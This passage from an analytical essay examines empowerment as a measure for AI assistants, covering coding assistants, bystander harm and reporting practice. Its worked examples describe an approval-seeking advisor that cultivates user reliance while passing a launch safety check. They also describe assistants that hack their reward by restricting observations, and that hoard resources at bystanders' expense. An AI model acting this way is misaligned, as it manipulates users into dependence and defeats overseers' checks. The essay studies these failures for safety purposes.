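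Later work narrowed the guarantee. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues proved a similar lower bound, but found pairs of situations in which the one with more empowerment offers less reward on average to an agent whose reward function is not yet known. In one pair, an agent in the situation with more empowerment can reliably reach either of two end states, while an agent in the other can aim for any of three but often lands in the wrong one.

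Ji and colleagues prove that when states are continuous, empowerment can grow without bound while the benefit shrinks to almost nothing. For example, a person who can place a cursor in any of 1,024 distinguishable positions within one millimetre has 10 bits of empowerment, but all the positions are worth nearly the same for any goal whose value changes smoothly across the screen.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants and changed both the actions and the horizon. The programmer's action is the next token they type, the state is the program text, and the discount factor is 0. The assistant learns to complete text that is predictable under another model and to stop where the next part becomes uncertain, so that the programmer decides what to write there.

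In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to one that suggested up to 20 tokens at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. The comparison assistant had no extra training, so the study can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of training on programs. A simulation that also included trained alternatives gives better evidence for the rule, because this assistant led to more correct programs than any of them.

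This method defines the state as the program's text, which determines which choices it protects. In the model, people only add text, so any later version of the program contains every token they typed. Effective empowerment is therefore the entropy of the next token. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "sum", that choice contributes one bit, as much as an even choice between two algorithms. If the state were the program's behaviour instead, the choice of name would contribute zero bits.

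### An advisor that cultivates reliance

An assistant's effect on a person can also build up over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models an advisor that can only send messages and earns approval for each one. At any moment, a fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice. The advisor can give its most helpful answer, which leaves ε unchanged, or a slightly less helpful one that raises ε by encouraging reliance. Approval rises with ε, because people who already defer to an advisor second-guess it less.

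In Oberman's worked example, a cultivating message costs 0.1 of immediate approval. It raises ε by 1% of the distance remaining to 1, and each unit of ε adds one unit of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade within a session, and γ is 0.95. A cultivating message in the first round of a session of τ rounds therefore brings in later approval worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(τ−1))

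This sum is 0.097 with 15 rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost by cultivating, and 0.102 with 16 rounds, which is more. The best advisor for approval therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions, although its reward function is the same in both.

With sixteen rounds, the harm is tiny. Only the first message leaves enough rounds for the advisor to gain more than it loses by sending it, so reliance ends at 1%. In a relationship with no end, the same advisor cultivates reliance for 64 rounds and stops when about 47% of the person's behaviour follows its advice. With γ at 0.99, it continues until about 90% does. In this example, ε is also the share of value that the person can no longer guarantee for themselves.

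A safety check at launch would miss this. Oberman considers a check that no message shifts the person's behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message passes, because ε is defined as the largest shift a message can cause. The messages also raise ε, so the limit rises too. He proves that no bound calculated from the starting level alone, without regard to the time horizon, can rule out an almost total loss.

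Two modelling choices can hide the advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance. If the modeller treats reliance as a constant instead of part of the state, cultivating it only lowers approval, so the best advisor never does it. If the model ends after 15 rounds, the incentive is missing even though reliance is part of the state.

Oberman also examines two safeguards that the conversation can't alter. One is a permanent cap on ε, which limits how much of the guarantee the person loses. With γ at 0.95, a cap of 1% limits the loss to 20% of the total value, but a cap of 5% or more gives no useful bound. The other is to reset reliance to zero often enough that cultivating it is never worthwhile. Neither safeguard reverses changes that the advisor has already caused in the person's circumstances.

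The numbers are illustrative. A software company could not achieve the assumed reset just by deleting a chat history, because reliance is a person's habit, and that person may start the next session as trusting as before.

### Different uses of a score

These dependencies matter least when the score is used to compare situations within one fixed model. Song and colleagues did this in a version of the shop administration site where the agent had to find a password and log in. Typing a valid password scored 0.21 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.15. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The comparison is still useful if the error is similar for both kinds of action, because shifting both scores by about the same amount doesn't change which is higher.

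Comparing systems also requires using the same outcomes, resolution, horizon and mix of tasks for each. GPT-4o scored 0.71 bits on the Reddit copy and 0.46 bits in shop administration, but it earned more reward in shop administration. The two sites have different pages and tasks, so we can't tell from the scores where the agent had more control. Even on a single site, the Qwen model's score was hard to compare with the others because the model visited external pages.

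A threshold is useful only if the level of the score means something. If the administrator of the office agent sets an alarm at 3 bits and uses the transcript as the state, the alarm goes off for the private notes and never for the payment. Ellis and colleagues' stopping rule has a better-defined scale because it depends on the probability of a whole stretch of text. Splitting a word into two tokens doesn't change that probability in principle, so the rule is additive, as length is. They still had to choose the level. In simulation, training examples ended before the text's estimated probability fell below about 80%. For the study with people, they used about 6%, after participants in a pilot tended to prefer that setting.

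A training objective needs the most robustness, because training searches for whatever raises the score, including actions whose main costs lie outside the model.

### Why optimisation spends what the model omits

Suppose an office has eight free meeting slots, and an assistant can reserve any number of them for a manager, who needs one. If it reserves k slots, the manager can choose among k outcomes, which gives a score of log₂ k bits. An assistant that maximises this score reserves all eight. Reserving the last slot adds only 0.19 bits and leaves the manager's colleagues with none, but the score doesn't count their options, so any gain is enough for the assistant to take it. A score that added the colleagues' bits to the manager's would be highest with four slots each.

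In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained assistants to help the user, including by raising the user's effective empowerment, and measured the bystander's effective empowerment separately. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander was disempowered in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions.

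The percentages describe artificial grids and depend on the reference assistant, so they don't predict how often real assistants harm bystanders. But on the same layouts, the rate of harm varied widely between assistants with different objectives, so the harm came partly from what the assistants maximised and not just from cramped surroundings. Yang and colleagues also found that more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

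An optimiser can also exploit the measurement itself. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict the information in its own observations could engage in reward hacking, raising its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Heitzig and Potham say that errors in their goal-based measure could arise from how the world model is trained, how detailed it is and which possible goals are chosen. Any of these could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. For example, a robot whose model wrongly assumes that everyone understands a new payment system would overestimate what people can do, and would have no reason to keep the old system running.

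Partly for this reason, they don't want a robot to maximise their measure outright. They expect it to miss some important aspects of power, which full maximisation could damage. Their robot chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to

2^(β × long-term score)

where β sets how strongly it favours higher scores. With β at 1, an action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely. With β at 10, it is 1,024 times as likely. A low β reduces the pressure to exploit small errors, at the price of more actions that the measure itself rates as harmful.

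This rule depends on how the modeller lists the robot's actions. If two buttons do the same thing, the robot's odds of doing it are double what they would be with one button, even though its empowerment is the same. To avoid this, the modeller would have to merge duplicates first, which requires deciding which differences between actions matter.

### Reporting the choices

These problems suggest a way to report a measure of power for a real system. Parts of it come from published proposals, and the rest is inferred from the examples:

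| Step | For the office agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the interface, resolution and horizon | One tool call, the state of the payment and of customers' inboxes, one day | Published: *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* asks for the coarse-graining or noise model, and *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* for matching observations and horizons |
| State the tasks and the people left out | Which requests the agent received; colleagues not measured | Inference |
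| Compare by inclusion first, and use numbers for the remaining pairs | Both permissions rank at least as high as either one | Published: Oberman's two layers; applying them to permissions is an inference |
| Recompute under several defensible choices, fixed in advance | Three kinds of state, each over one call and over one day | Inference; Song and colleagues' tests of encoders and wording are a partial precedent |
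| Report the rankings that survive, and the choices that reverse the others | Notes against payment: no stable ranking | Inference |
| For a threshold or an objective, measure again during use | Repeat after every change in permissions, memory or session length | Inference from Oberman's advisor |

Inclusion works well for permissions because an administrator often adds one without removing any others. The agent can then do everything it could do before, so the smaller set of permissions can't rank higher under any choice of outcomes. This fails if the recorded outcome includes the list of permissions, because every outcome with the new permission then differs from every outcome without it, and inclusion no longer ranks the two situations.

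Deciding which choices are defensible takes the most judgement. A built agent's interface rules out some choices. For the people affected, a reasonable test is whether anyone would object to losing the options that a description leaves out. By this test, the office agent's notes belong in the description if anyone will act on them, but can be left out if the agent deletes them unread. Fixing the alternatives before computing scores makes it harder to keep only those that give a welcome answer. A ranking that holds under three kinds of state could still change under a fourth, so the report should list the choices tested and not call the ranking independent of representation.

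In the advisor example, a monthly check of ε would detect growing reliance only if the analyst could tell how much of the person's behaviour results from the advice. A person who takes the advised route to work might have taken it anyway. The analyst therefore needs to know what the person would have done alone, which becomes harder to find out as the person does less without the advisor.
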